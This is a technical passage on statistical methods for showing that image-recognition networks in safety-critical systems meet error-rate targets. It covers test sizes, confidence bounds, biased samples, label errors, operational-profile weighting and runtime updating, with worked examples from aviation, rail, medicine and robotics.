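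Geng and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a standard test problem in which a car has to climb a hill and a network estimates its position from images. They divided the possible states of the car into regions and gave each its own error bound, so that large errors in one region would not loosen the bounds elsewhere. From these bounds they calculated the range of states the car could reach, which was significantly smaller than with an earlier method that varied the bounds over time. They got a similar result for a small racing car that senses its surroundings with a laser. Because successive errors in a run depend on each other, they calibrated with whole runs from randomly chosen starting points.

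### Averages and subgroups

The guarantee no longer applies if the system moves to a clinic with a different camera or sicker patients, because exchangeability fails. Even when exchangeability holds, an average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of diseased patients belong to one group and 10% to another, and the system misses 3% of the first group and 23% of the second. The overall miss rate is 5%, so the system meets a 5% target even though it misses nearly one in four diseased patients in the smaller group.

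The IDx-DR trial found no significant effect of age, sex, race or ethnicity on sensitivity, but it included only 198 patients with the disease, so a sizeable difference could easily have gone undetected. For example, the system detected 16 of the 19 patients whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. The 95% interval for this sensitivity runs from 60.4% to 96.6%, so the true sensitivity in this group could be well below or above the overall figure.

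Developers can instead calibrate a separate cut-off for each group, which gives each group its own guarantee. For a 5% limit on misses, each group then needs at least 19 diseased patients, and far more to keep the cut-off from depending heavily on chance. The program must also identify each new patient's group, which is easy for age or type of camera but harder for an undiagnosed early cataract. Developers cannot keep narrowing the groups, because a group containing only the next patient has no calibration data. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which groups need their own limit. The German results suggest including older patients and those with cataracts, and also limiting how often the system fails to give a result in each group.

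## How many test images show that the target is met

If each group of patients has its own limit on misses, developers need enough test cases in every group. The number depends on the limit, the confidence they want and how many errors the network makes in the test, and it is simplest to calculate when the network makes no errors.

### Tests without an error

Suppose a network misses a fraction p of the objects it meets in use, and testers show it n independent examples drawn from the operational profile. It detects one with probability 1 − p, and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. Testers want a network this bad to pass no more than 5% of the time, so they set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

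n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, n is roughly 3/p. If the network detects all n objects, p is a 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate. The method used to calculate such a bound gives a value at or above the true miss rate in at least 95% of repeated tests.

| Target | Error-free tests needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% of images (runway sign network) | 29 images |
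| 0.0016 per obstacle (one module of the freight train) | about 1,870 obstacle encounters |
| 2 × 10^-4 per taxi operation (runway sign system) | about 15,000 taxi operations |
| 10^-7 per hour (the freight train's whole detection system) | about 30 million hours |

The first three tests are feasible. An aircraft that passes a No Entry sign on each of eight taxi operations a day would need about five years to complete 15,000 of them, but a fleet of 20 would need about three months. Thirty million hours is more than 3,400 years of continuous running.

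The confidence level is also a choice. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 does not prescribe one, and its example uses 67%. They calculate that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. That factor is right for a starting level of 63%, but from 67% it would be about 4.2. At 63% confidence, a test needs only 1/p examples, a third of the number needed for 95%, but a network exactly at the limit would pass 37% of the time.

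In a test at 95% confidence, a network that misses the target has at most a 5% chance of passing. This does not mean that a network that passes has a 95% probability of meeting the target. If a supplier submitted only networks that miss the target, every network that passed would miss it.

### Allowing for some errors

A test that allows no misses needs relatively few images, but most good networks fail it. A network whose miss rate is half the permitted limit passes only about 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a network needs a miss rate of about 1/58 of the limit.

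Testers can instead plan a longer test and allow some misses. They use the binomial formula to choose a length at which a network at the limit would stay within the allowed number of misses only 5% of the time. For the limit of 2 × 10^-4 missed signs per taxi operation, this gives:

| Misses allowed | Taxi operations needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 |
| 1 | 23,700 |
| 2 | 31,500 |
| 5 | 52,600 |
| 10 | 84,800 |

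With ten misses allowed, a network at half the limit passes about 77% of the time.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger example, in which a car has to stop at stop signs. A failure occurs if the network misses a sign without warning the rest of the system that it may be wrong. The accepted probability of failure is 0.002 per image of a sign, and the required confidence is 99.99%. If the network gives no warnings, it must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 test images. A network exactly at the limit would miss 200 on average, and would miss fewer than 149 less than once in 10,000 tests. At 95% confidence, the test could allow up to 176 misses.

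About 4,600 images without a miss would also satisfy the 99.99% requirement. However, a network with a true miss rate of 0.12%, well within the limit, would pass this test only about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 99% of the time for the test with 100,000 images.

Testers have to fix the length of a test and the number of allowed misses before it starts. Suppose they plan 15,000 taxi operations without a miss, see one miss, and continue to 23,700. If they see a second, they continue to 31,500. Each row of the table is valid by itself, but a network at the limit now has three chances to pass, so it passes about 9.4% of the time instead of 5%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore say that after a failed test the developers must start a new test, and may have to modify the system first.

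A sequential test lets testers check the results as they arrive. It compares how probable the data would be with an unacceptable failure rate and with a better one, and stops when one probability is sufficiently higher than the other. A failure makes the test longer but does not force a restart. However, the shortest possible sequential test is usually longer than an error-free test. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, it can be shorter only if even a system with the better rate would fail the test more than 92% of the time. They also criticize an earlier proposal for driver assistance systems because its two rates were badly chosen, so the test did not reliably reject unacceptable systems.

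### Why Pai asks for 26,393 samples

Pai limits the true miss rate per image to 12.4% and the measured rate to 10%, and requires far more than 29 images. Pai wants the two rates to differ by no more than 0.012, half of the gap between the limits, except with a probability of 0.001. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of n independent results is likely to be from its true value:

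P(|measured rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · e^(−2nε²).

If the right-hand side may be at most δ, then

n ≥ ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²) = ln(2,000) ÷ (2 × 0.012²), or 26,393 samples.

The inequality holds for any result between 0 and 1, whatever its distribution, so it has to cover an error rate of 50%, where results vary most by chance. Pai calls the sample size a pessimistic worst case and suggests that a normal approximation to the binomial distribution could give a smaller one.

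At a miss rate of 12.4%, the normal approximation needs only about 8,200 samples for the same ε and δ. Testers can reduce this further because they only need to know that a network with a true miss rate above 12.4% would rarely have a measured rate of 10% or less. This requires a margin in one direction only, and the margin can be the whole gap of 0.024 between the two rates instead of 0.012. About 1,800 samples are then enough at 99.9% confidence.

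The difference grows as the target becomes stricter. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses fewer than 2 × 10^-4 of signs, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 37 million taxi operations without a miss, compared with 15,000 by the binomial formula. The normal approximation is also unsuitable, because a network with exactly that miss rate would average only three misses in 15,000 operations. Testers should use the exact binomial formula whenever each result is either right or wrong. Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for graded results, such as how much of a sign lies inside the box the network draws around it.

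Pai suggests using the same calculation to choose the number of training images. This suggestion is mistaken as it stands, because developers fit the network to those images, so its errors on them are not independent samples of its errors in use.

All these methods also assume that samples are independent. At 12 images per approach, 26,393 images could come from only 2,200 approaches. If the correlation between errors on any two images of the same approach is 0.5, the images provide only as much information as about 4,060 independent ones, because the standard correction divides their number by 1 + 11 × 0.5. Using one image per approach, or counting each whole approach as one sample, is safer.

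### Targets too strict for testing

A stricter target requires proportionally more tests. Showing that a system meets the aviation limit of 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour would take three billion hours of testing without an error. A thousand copies running continuously would need about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method could establish such rates for software. Ordinary testing takes far too long, and they found that the problem isn't solved by reliability growth models, which use the failures recorded during development to predict how rare failures will become as programmers correct the faults. Littlewood and Strigini described the same limit that year. Littlewood likewise concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that one can scientifically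 claim only relatively modest levels of reliability.

The arithmetic applies to CNNs as much as to other software, but only very strict targets are impractical to confirm by testing. Tests can readily show that a CNN meets a limit of one miss in ten images, or even one missed sign in 5,000 taxi operations.

With recorded images, collecting the data takes far longer than running the test. The freight train meets an obstacle or a badly degraded image about twice a day, so its limit of 10^-7 per hour allows a miss probability of 1.2 × 10^-6 per encounter. Showing that a network meets this limit takes about 2.5 million encounters without an error. A computer that processes ten a second could finish in about three days, but collecting that many independent encounters on one train, and labelling them correctly, would take about 3,400 years. Staged or simulated encounters would be quicker to produce,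 but the developers would also have to show that they resemble real ones.

### Samples that are not random

Goldman and Tsotsos raise another objection, which applies even to modest targets. They argue that image collections are almost never random samples, so the formulas above do not apply to them. Someone who collects photographs from the internet or drives around with a camera may unknowingly favor images that are easier for the network.

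They use a formula from survey research. Let N be the number of images that could occur, n the number in the test, and ρ the correlation between whether an image is in the test and whether the network labels it correctly. Then the typical squared error of the measured accuracy is approximately

ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the results, at most 1/4. Suppose the test contains half of all possible images and ρ is 0.1. The squared error is then up to 0.0025, which means that the measured accuracy is typically off by as much as five percentage points. A random sample of only 100 images would do as well. If there are 10^20 possible images, half of them is 5 × 10^19, and from this Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that nobody will ever have enough.

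This last step does not follow. A correlation of 0.1 is possible when the test contains half of all images, but not when it contains a tiny fraction of them. The paper gives a limit under which a million images out of 10^20 cannot have a correlation much above 10^-7. The error in a small sample depends on how strongly the collectors favoured easy images, not on the total number of images. If hard images are half as common in the test as in use, and the network errs only on hard images, the measured error rate is about half the true one. This error is serious, but developers could correct it if they knew its size.

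The stronger part of the argument is that ρ is usually unknown. It can't be calculated from the test results, and a larger collection made in the same way has the same bias. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. An upper confidence bound from a biased collection looks precise but accounts only for chance variation.

Random samples of images do exist, however. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of all the X-rays that one hospital takes in a year, which can serve as a random sample for that hospital if its X-rays change little from year to year. An airline could also record every approach to a No Entry sign. For a narrow and stable use, the objection is mainly a reason to collect the test data differently, but it is much harder to answer for a car that its owner may drive anywhere.

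### Splitting the target to shorten the test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the distance that a car with automatic emergency braking must drive in tests. They found that several had potential, but none could fully replace driving on real roads.

One way is to count a more frequent event that precedes the failure. The system brakes unnecessarily only after it falsely predicts a collision, and not every false prediction leads to braking. If testers know what fraction of false predictions lead to braking, they can convert the limit on unnecessary braking into a looser limit on false predictions.

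Directly testing the invented limit of 5 × 10^-5 unnecessary brakings per hour would take about 60,000 hours. If at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, the system may make 5 × 10^-3 false predictions per hour. Testers could confirm this rate in about 740 hours if no false prediction occurred, using 97.5% confidence for each part of the calculation to get 95% overall. But they also have to show that at most one false prediction in 100 leads to braking, which takes about 370 false predictions with no braking. At the permitted rate, collecting these on the road would take about 74,000 hours, longer than the direct test.

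The method therefore saves time only if the false predictions come from a source other than the new vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to run the new software on recordings from older vehicles. Developers then have to show that the false predictions on these recordings resemble those in the new vehicle, and no established method exists to adjust for the differences.

Redundancy can reduce the number of test obstacles even further, but only if the modules fail independently. Testing one freight train module against its limit of 0.0016 takes 1,870 obstacles, compared with 2.5 million for the complete system. (For 95% confidence that all three modules meet the limit, each needs about 2,560.) However, confirming by testing that the modules fail independently takes about as many obstacles as testing the complete system.

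Butler and Finelli reach the same conclusion for separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Experiments cannot justify the assumption that the programs fail independently at very low failure rates, and Butler and Finelli consider the subjective arguments for this assumption too weak to treat it as an axiom.

Another option is to detect errors in use. In the stop-sign example, Kläs and colleagues suppose that a monitor warns about 85 of roughly 200 misses. That is 42.5%, but developers can be 99.99% confident only that the monitor catches at least about 30% of misses. The network can then miss about 43% more signs than would be acceptable without the monitor. The calculation does not include false warnings. Developers have to limit these too, because a monitor that warned about every image would catch every miss.

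### Testing by classes of obstacle

Gleirscher and colleagues propose another method for the freight train because they think estimating small error rates directly requires too many images. According to a calculation they cite, confirming an error rate of about 10^-12 would take about 10^13 images.

The method first divides all the images that the network recognizes as obstacles into classes. Two images belong to the same class if one can be gradually changed into the other without the network's output changing along the way. Testers then draw obstacle images at random from a large database until they have seen every class at least once.

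This is the coupon collector's problem, named after a person who collects one coupon of each kind from randomly filled packets. If class i has probability p_i, the expected number of draws is

E = ∫ [1 − Π (1 − e^(−p_i·x))] dx, from x = 0 to infinity,

where the product Π runs over all classes. With ten equally common classes, testers need about 29 draws on average. If many obstacle images fit no class, the developers retrain the network with more images, work out the new classes and start again.

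After successful runs, the testers suppose they have overlooked one more class of obstacles, which the network does not recognize. They calculate how many runs they would need to see an example of it with high probability, and continue until they have done that many. If none appears, they conclude that the list of classes is complete.

The method doesn't reduce the number of images needed to establish a low miss rate. An obstacle image that fits no class is one that the network misses. If such images make up a fraction p of all obstacle images, testers need about 3/p independent draws to see at least one with 95% probability, regardless of the number of known classes. As in the error-free test, that is 1,870 images for the module's limit of 0.0016 and about three trillion for 10^-12.

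The database may also be too small. Testers put each image back after drawing it, so they can make a million draws from 10,000 photographs. But if no photograph shows a fallen tree, testers will not discover that the network misses fallen trees, however many draws they make. The classes could still help developers find kinds of obstacle with few test images, if they can calculate the classes for a large network.

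### Using evidence from before the test

Developers usually know something about a network before they test it. With Bayesian statistics, they can express what they already believe as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, called a prior, and update it with the test results. The updated distribution gives the probability that the network meets the target, which a classical hypothesis test does not.

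The choice of prior can change the length of the test considerably. Betschinske and colleagues compare two priors that are both meant to represent ignorance. A flat prior treats all failure rates equally and gives the familiar test length of 3/p. Jeffreys' prior puts more weight on rates near zero and gives about 1.92/p. For the freight train's target, Jeffreys' prior shortens the test from 30 million hours to 19 million without any additional evidence. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way of including other knowledge.

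Even with the flat prior, an error-free test is weak evidence about the more distant future. After t hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is only 50%.

A prior can also include results from an earlier version of the system. If developers counted 20 million failure-free hours of the old version in full, they would need only 10 million more from the new one. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even a small change to the software can alter its behaviour substantially, and that there is no standard way to discount old results.

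Conservative Bayesian inference requires less information. Developers need not specify a whole distribution, only how confident they are in one statement, such as "the miss rate is at most a". Let θ be this confidence before the test, and let p be the limit, which is higher than a. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that agrees with the statement: a miss rate of exactly a with probability θ, and one just above the limit with probability 1 − θ. After n tests without a miss, the probability that the system meets the limit is at least

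θ(1 − a)^n ÷ [θ(1 − a)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose that developers are 80% confident before testing that the runway system misses at most 2 × 10^-5 of signs, a tenth of the limit. They then need about 8,700 taxi operations without a miss to reach a 95% probability that the system meets the limit, compared with 15,000 in the ordinary test. If they are only 50% confident, they need about 16,400, so the prior knowledge doesn't reduce the testing required. The method is attractive because developers have to defend only one number, their prior confidence. But the result depends heavily on that number, and 80% confidence in a miss rate ten times below the limit needs good evidence.

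Kaindl and Kramer would also use evidence from training. Generalization bounds from learning theory give an upper limit on the true error rate, based on the errors on the training images and a measure of the network's complexity. A tight bound would let developers use millions of images they already have. But in 2020, Kaindl and Kramer acknowledged that even a promising recent bound was orders of magnitude away from the measured error. A bound this loose can help developers choose between networks, but it can't show that a network meets a target.

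### Errors in the test itself

A test that is large enough can still give the wrong answer if the labels are wrong. If a stop sign is half hidden by a branch and both the person labelling the image and the network miss it, the test counts the network's output as correct. Kläs and colleagues point out that images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network too, so wrong labels may hide a disproportionate number of misses.

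They therefore assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss, and subtract the share of wrong labels from the target. If 0.1% of labels are wrong, the target falls from 0.2% to 0.1%, and the network must miss fewer than 64 signs in 100,000 images instead of fewer than 149. If 0.2% of labels were wrong, no number of test images could show that the network meets the target. For strict targets, checking the existing labels can be more useful than collecting more images. Developers can estimate the share of wrong labels by having several people label the same images, although this will not reveal mistakes that they all make.

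Near-duplicates cause another kind of error. If developers divide the frames of a video at random between training and testing, many test images will be almost identical to training images. Suppose this is true of 20% of the test images, and the network misses no signs in them. If it misses 12.5% of signs in new images, its measured miss rate will be 10%. The network will then meet Pai's limit for the test even though its true miss rate is above 12.4%. Developers can avoid this by keeping all images from the same approach in the same set, or better, all images from the same airport. For medical images, they should keep each patient's images in the same set.

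Repeated use of a test set also makes it less reliable. Suppose developers test 20 versions of a network, each with a miss rate exactly at the limit. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developers can correct for this by giving each version only a 0.25% chance of passing. For the runway system, this correction lengthens the error-free test from 15,000 to about 30,000 taxi operations. Geifman and El-Yaniv make the same kind of correction when their algorithm tries several cut-offs.

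This correction works if the developers learn only whether each version passed. If they train the next version on the test images that the last one got wrong, the test set has become part of the training data. They then need new test images, preferably held by someone outside the development team, as in the IDx-DR trial.

Goldman and Tsotsos cite a study in which image classifiers did much worse on new test sets than on the well-known originals, although the researchers had collected the new images in the same way. Repeated use of the originals may explain the drop, or the new images may have been slightly harder. Either way, a good result on a public test set is weak evidence that a network meets a target in use.

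Retraining creates a new network, so the old network's test results no longer establish the error rate. Retraining that corrects 100 known errors can introduce others on images the old network labelled correctly. Kaindl and Kramer note that the safety standard IEC 61508 describes how to estimate software reliability from previous use, but only for exactly the same software. Gleirscher and colleagues likewise require testers to repeat their verification runs after retraining.

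After a small change to a network, developers may be able to reuse some of the old evidence. If the old and new networks give different labels on a fraction d of images in use, the new network's pmi can exceed the old one's by at most d. Developers can estimate d from unlabelled images, which are much cheaper to collect. If the old network's pmi is at most 10^-4 and the limit is 2 × 10^-4, they need to show that d is at most 10^-4. With 97.5% confidence in each of the two bounds, this takes about 37,000 independent images on which the networks always agree. Such agreement may be realistic when developers store the same weights with slightly less precision, but a newly trained network will probably disagree with the old one far more often and need a complete new test.

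## Weighting errors by the conditions of use

Retraining is only one reason why an old test result can lose its validity. A network may stay exactly the same while the people who use it take it into different conditions. Suppose a network misclassifies 1% of images by day and 10% at night. If a fraction q of its images come from the night, then

pmi = 0.01 × (1 − q) + 0.10 × q = 0.01 + 0.09 × q.

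| Share of night images | pmi |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% |

If the limit is 2%, the network meets it only when night images make up less than about 11% of the total. A test set with equal numbers of day and night images would give an error rate of 5.5%, which is misleading for a car that its owner rarely drives after dark. Testers can correct this without a new test set by measuring the two error rates separately and weighting them by how often each condition occurs in use. Measuring the error rates requires labelled images, but a record of when people use the system is enough to set the weights.

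Day and night are a coarse division, since an unlit lane in the rain is much harder than a bright city street. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to thousands of small regions, called cells. Dong and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later extended the method to images.

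### Four steps from cells to pmi

A challenge from the company Siemens Mobility illustrates the method. Each input is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and the network assigns it to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights.

They first divided the square into cells so small that every point in a cell should have the same correct label. This works if points with different labels are always some minimum distance apart. From the data, they estimated that cells could be up to 0.004013 wide, and they chose a width of 0.004, which gives 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

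Next, they estimate how often an input falls into each cell. Simply counting data points would give every empty cell a probability of zero. They instead use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth hill over each data point and averages the hills. For a single input variable, the estimated density at x is

f(x) = (1 ÷ nh) × Σ K((x − X_j) ÷ h), summed over the n data points X_j.

Here K is the shape of the hill, such as a bell curve, and h sets its width. The probability of cell i, Op_i, is approximately the density at its centre times its area.

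The third step is to estimate the error rate within each cell, λ_i. Testers draw random points in the cell and measure the share that the network labels wrongly. They take the correct label from the labelled data points in the cell. If those labels conflict, the testers set λ_i to 1, the worst possible value. If the cell has no data points, they treat the label the network gives to most of the random points as correct.

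Finally, they combine the estimates:

pmi = Σ Op_i × λ_i, summed over all cells.

This is the day and night calculation with 62,500 conditions instead of two. Both factors are uncertain, so the testers also calculate the variance of the result,

V = Σ [λ_i² × V(Op_i) + Op_i² × V(λ_i) + V(Op_i) × V(λ_i)],

where V(Op_i) and V(λ_i) are the variances of the separate estimates. The upper confidence bound is then pmi + z × √V, with z = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

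### Results in two dimensions

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on the Siemens data and on two artificial sets of points:

| Data | Test error | Average cell error, unweighted | Estimated pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 |
| Sparse points | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 |
| Dense points | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 |

In the Siemens example, the network makes most of its errors near the border between the two classes, where inputs are also most common. Weighting therefore raises the estimate by 64%. In the sparse set, inputs are spread more evenly over the square, so weighting makes little difference.

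The published upper bound for the Siemens example is 0.004899, which is inconsistent with the variance of 0.000004 printed beside it. That variance gives a bound of 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.002, or about 0.0088. The printed bound would follow if 0.000004 were the standard deviation, and the other two examples also match, within rounding, if their variances are read as standard deviations. The column may therefore be mislabelled, but a cautious engineer would use 0.0088 until the researchers confirm the mistake.

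A larger problem is that the estimated pmi is so far below the test error. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile. If this is true of the test points, the test error is already an unbiased estimate of pmi, and the cells aren't needed. They interpret the low cell error as a sign of robustness, but the labels guessed for empty cells could also explain it. If the network is wrong throughout an empty cell, its wrong label wins the vote and the cell's estimated error rate is zero.

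Guessed labels should cause the most trouble where data are sparse, and the gap between the test error and the estimated pmi is widest there. The test error is nearly ten times the estimate for the sparse set and only 1.5 times for the dense one. Chance may also contribute if the test sets were small. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the vote relies on a strong assumption, because the network may do worse than random guessing in some regions. They suggest that people could label some of the empty cells. Until that happens, the test error is the safer figure for a reliability claim.

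The upper bound also depends on treating all the estimates as independent, which Dong and colleagues accept is hard to justify. Neighbouring cells get their probabilities from the same data points, so if one estimate is too low, the next one probably is too. If 62,500 equal contributions rose and fell together, the standard deviation of their sum would be 250 times as large as with independent errors. The cell probabilities add up to one, so they cannot all be too low, but all those near the border could be, and most of the network's errors are there.

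### Extending the method to images

Images have too many dimensions to divide into cells in this way. Even splitting the range of each colour value in half would produce about 10^59,000 cells for images of 256 by 256 pixels.

Dong and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together. One compresses an image into a few numbers, and the other reconstructs the image from them. The researchers used eight numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for small colour photographs. They estimate how common different images are in this compressed space, turn compressed points back into images, and test the classifier on many slightly altered versions of each one. The number of regions they can afford to test is limited, so they draw k regions at random and calculate a weighted average:

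pmi ≈ Σ w_i × λ_i ÷ Σ w_i, summed over the k regions,

where w_i is the estimated frequency of region i.

Errors within a region can be very rare, and estimating a probability of one in a million by simple random sampling takes millions of images. The researchers reduce this number with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Testers keep the tenth of the samples closest to an error, generate new samples at least as close, and repeat. Because each stage keeps a tenth of the samples, six stages correspond to a probability of one in a million. At 1,000 samples per stage, the test would need about 6,000 in total.

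Weighting regions by how often their conditions occur can count common conditions twice. The regions surround images from the collected data set, so if that set already represents use, common conditions have more regions. Suppose 90% of the images were taken by day and 10% by night, and that both kinds cover equally large parts of the compressed space. Weighting them nine to one would give the day about 98.8% of the total weight. For the network with error rates of 1% by day and 10% by night, the estimate would be 1.1% instead of the correct 1.9%. Testers should use a plain average if the images already represent use, and weights only if the mix of conditions in the images differs from the mix in use.

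Such differences are common because developers often collect similar numbers of images in every category so that the network performs well on all of them. Dong and colleagues suggest building a separate operational data set from historical records, simulation and expert knowledge. It needs no human labels, so it is much cheaper than another test set.

Even with the right weights, the estimate may not match the error rate in use. In the 2021 study, the estimated pmi was 3.7% for digits and 23.4% for photographs, while the test errors were 2.4% and 8.5%. The estimates are higher mainly because they include altered images, which the method treats as equally probable throughout a region. Real changes in lighting affect many pixels together and may occur much more or less often than these alterations. The classifier also receives reconstructed images, which lose some background detail, instead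 of the camera's originals.

Assuming that each region has a single correct label is also riskier for images. For the photographs, Dong and colleagues allow each colour value to change by up to 0.100 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 steps out of 255. At dusk, a pedestrian in dark clothes may differ from the road by less than that, so the same region could contain images with a visible pedestrian and images without one. The minimum distance between differently labelled photographs in a collection gives little information about such cases unless the collection includes them.

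### Two robots

Dong and colleagues applied the method to the underwater robot for which they had sought a human benchmark. In a simulated tank, the robot's CNN had to detect six kinds of object, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the cage where the robot docks. The researchers trained one version normally and another with adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to cause errors.

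Average precision scores a detector from 0 to 1 by combining the share of objects it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. On test images, adversarial training lowered the mean score from 0.917 to 0.854. It still reduced the estimated pmi, because the network made fewer errors on altered images.

The result was different for a ground robot, a real vehicle that had to recognize five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered its mean score on test images from 0.988 to 0.801. The score for one-way signs fell from 0.990 to 0.520, while the score for cross signs hardly changed. Dong and colleagues conclude that adversarial training can harm reliability when it lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much.

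In the photograph experiment, adversarial training raised the test error from 8.5% to 16.3% but reduced the estimated pmi. The normally trained network is probably better if the camera delivers mostly ordinary images, but the adversarially trained one may be better if many images are altered in the way the method assumes. Developers therefore have to establish how common such alterations are before they use the estimated pmi to choose between the two.

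The robot studies demonstrate the method but do not show that either robot is reliable enough. In the underwater study, the researchers simplified the data by removing images with more than one kind of object, although a robot near a pipeline may well see several kinds at once. The method also covers only classification, so it does not count errors in which a detector recognizes a pipe correctly but places it in the wrong position or reports it too late.

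### Accepting a few failures or none

The cell method allows the network to be wrong on a small proportion of the images in a region, whereas a local robustness proof requires that it be wrong on none. Dong and colleagues prefer to measure the proportion because a proof gives only a yes or no answer, which is the same for a region with one error in a billion images as for one with errors on 40% of them. They add that every practical application has an acceptable level of risk, so a failure probability below that level is good enough.

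This argument works if the alterations are random, as with sensor noise. If all altered images are equally probable and one in a million causes an error, the risk is one in a million. The argument fails if somebody chooses the alteration. An attacker who puts a sticker on a stop sign can use a program to search for a pattern that makes the network misclassify the sign. The proportion of harmful patterns then matters much less than whether the attacker can find one and apply it.

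Engineers can include noise and attacks in the same calculation. Suppose random noise causes an error on one image in a million, while an attacker interferes with one image in 10,000 and always finds a harmful alteration if there is one. In the verification competition that Ladner and colleagues report, such an alteration existed for about 11% of the photographs. Attacks would then cause about 1.1 × 10^-5 errors per image, 11 times as many as noise. The frequency of attacks is the least reliable of these numbers, because attackers can wait for a moment when an error does the most harm, and a successful method can spread quickly. Where an attack is plausible, engineers should require that no alteration within the attacker's reach causes a dangerous error, and use the proportion of errors only for noise.

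### Use outside the intended conditions

No weighting can account for a condition that the developers never tested. Kläs and colleagues deal with this in their stop-sign example, where the network may miss at most 0.2% of signs and the intended scope is public streets in Germany. A driver may cross into France, or the authorities may change the design of the sign. Nobody can test every possibility outside the scope, so the researchers assume that the network misses every sign there:

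P(miss) ≤ p_test × (1 − p_out) + p_out.

Here p_test is the upper confidence bound on the miss rate within the scope, and p_out is the share of signs outside it. If p_out is 0.05%, the highest permitted value of p_test falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%. If p_out reached 0.2%, even a test with no misses would not be enough.

Kläs and colleagues estimate p_out from records of where vehicles have driven, changes in road signs and expert judgement. They expect p_out to increase over time, so a target that the network meets at release may become impossible to justify a few years later.

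Detecting use outside the scope can recover some of the lost margin if the car then responds safely. If half of these cases occur abroad and a satellite positioning check detects 99% of those abroad, undetected cases make up only about 0.025% of signs, and the limit on p_test rises to about 0.175%.

More advanced detectors compare new images statistically with familiar ones. Developers can count how often such a detector gives a false alarm on familiar images, but they have no representative sample of unfamiliar images on which to measure how many it misses. A detector that performs well on photographs of fog, for instance, may still miss a new kind of road sign. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence but consider it questionable to include them in the calculation. This is sensible because an extra safeguard can be useful even when nobody can say how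 much it reduces the risk.

Conditions can also vary within the intended scope. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes re-estimating confidence in the detector while a car parks itself. It traces the hazard of hitting a pedestrian back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain, light and speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by conditional probabilities, combines these measurements with evidence about the training data and the detector. The network then estimates how safely the detector is working and how uncertain that estimate is.

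They also use simulations to refine the limits on each condition, and the resulting rules need human review. For example, above a certain amount of rain, one pair of rules permits operation when visibility is below about 2,600 metres but not when it is better. This is the opposite of what one would expect, and may only reflect the particular simulation runs.

### Updating the estimates with CUBICS

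Developers can also update the error rates themselves with data from use. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) suggest running a network in shadow mode, in which it processes real images but does not influence the vehicle. This still requires someone to identify which of the network's outputs were wrong.

CUBICS divides the intended conditions into situations, such as a clear day or a rainy night, and keeps a separate count for each. With the researchers' standard settings, r successes and s failures in a situation give

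estimated probability of success = (r + 1) ÷ (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2).

A situation with no data starts at a probability of 50% and an uncertainty of 1. The method then weights each situation by how often it occurs to get an overall estimate.

Herd and colleagues tested this with YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on a collection of 100,000 driving images. They trained it on 70,000 images and divided another 10,000 by weather and time of day. For people, the results included:

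| Situation | Detected | Missed | Estimated sensitivity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity in fog runs from about 8% to 45%, so the detector very probably does worse there than on a clear day. However, the 22 people may come from only a few images, which would weaken the evidence. Herd and colleagues suggest either testing the detector more in these conditions or not using it in them. They also point out that a missed person may be nearby and fully visible or far away and mostly hidden, so none of these percentages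 directly measures danger.

The starting assumption matters only where data are scarce. Raising the sensitivity assumed before the test from 10% to 90% moved the estimate for clear days by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the estimate for foggy dawns rose from 21.7% to 28.3%. The detector missed the only example of a truck on a foggy night. CUBICS estimates the sensitivity for that case at 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more informative than reporting zero.

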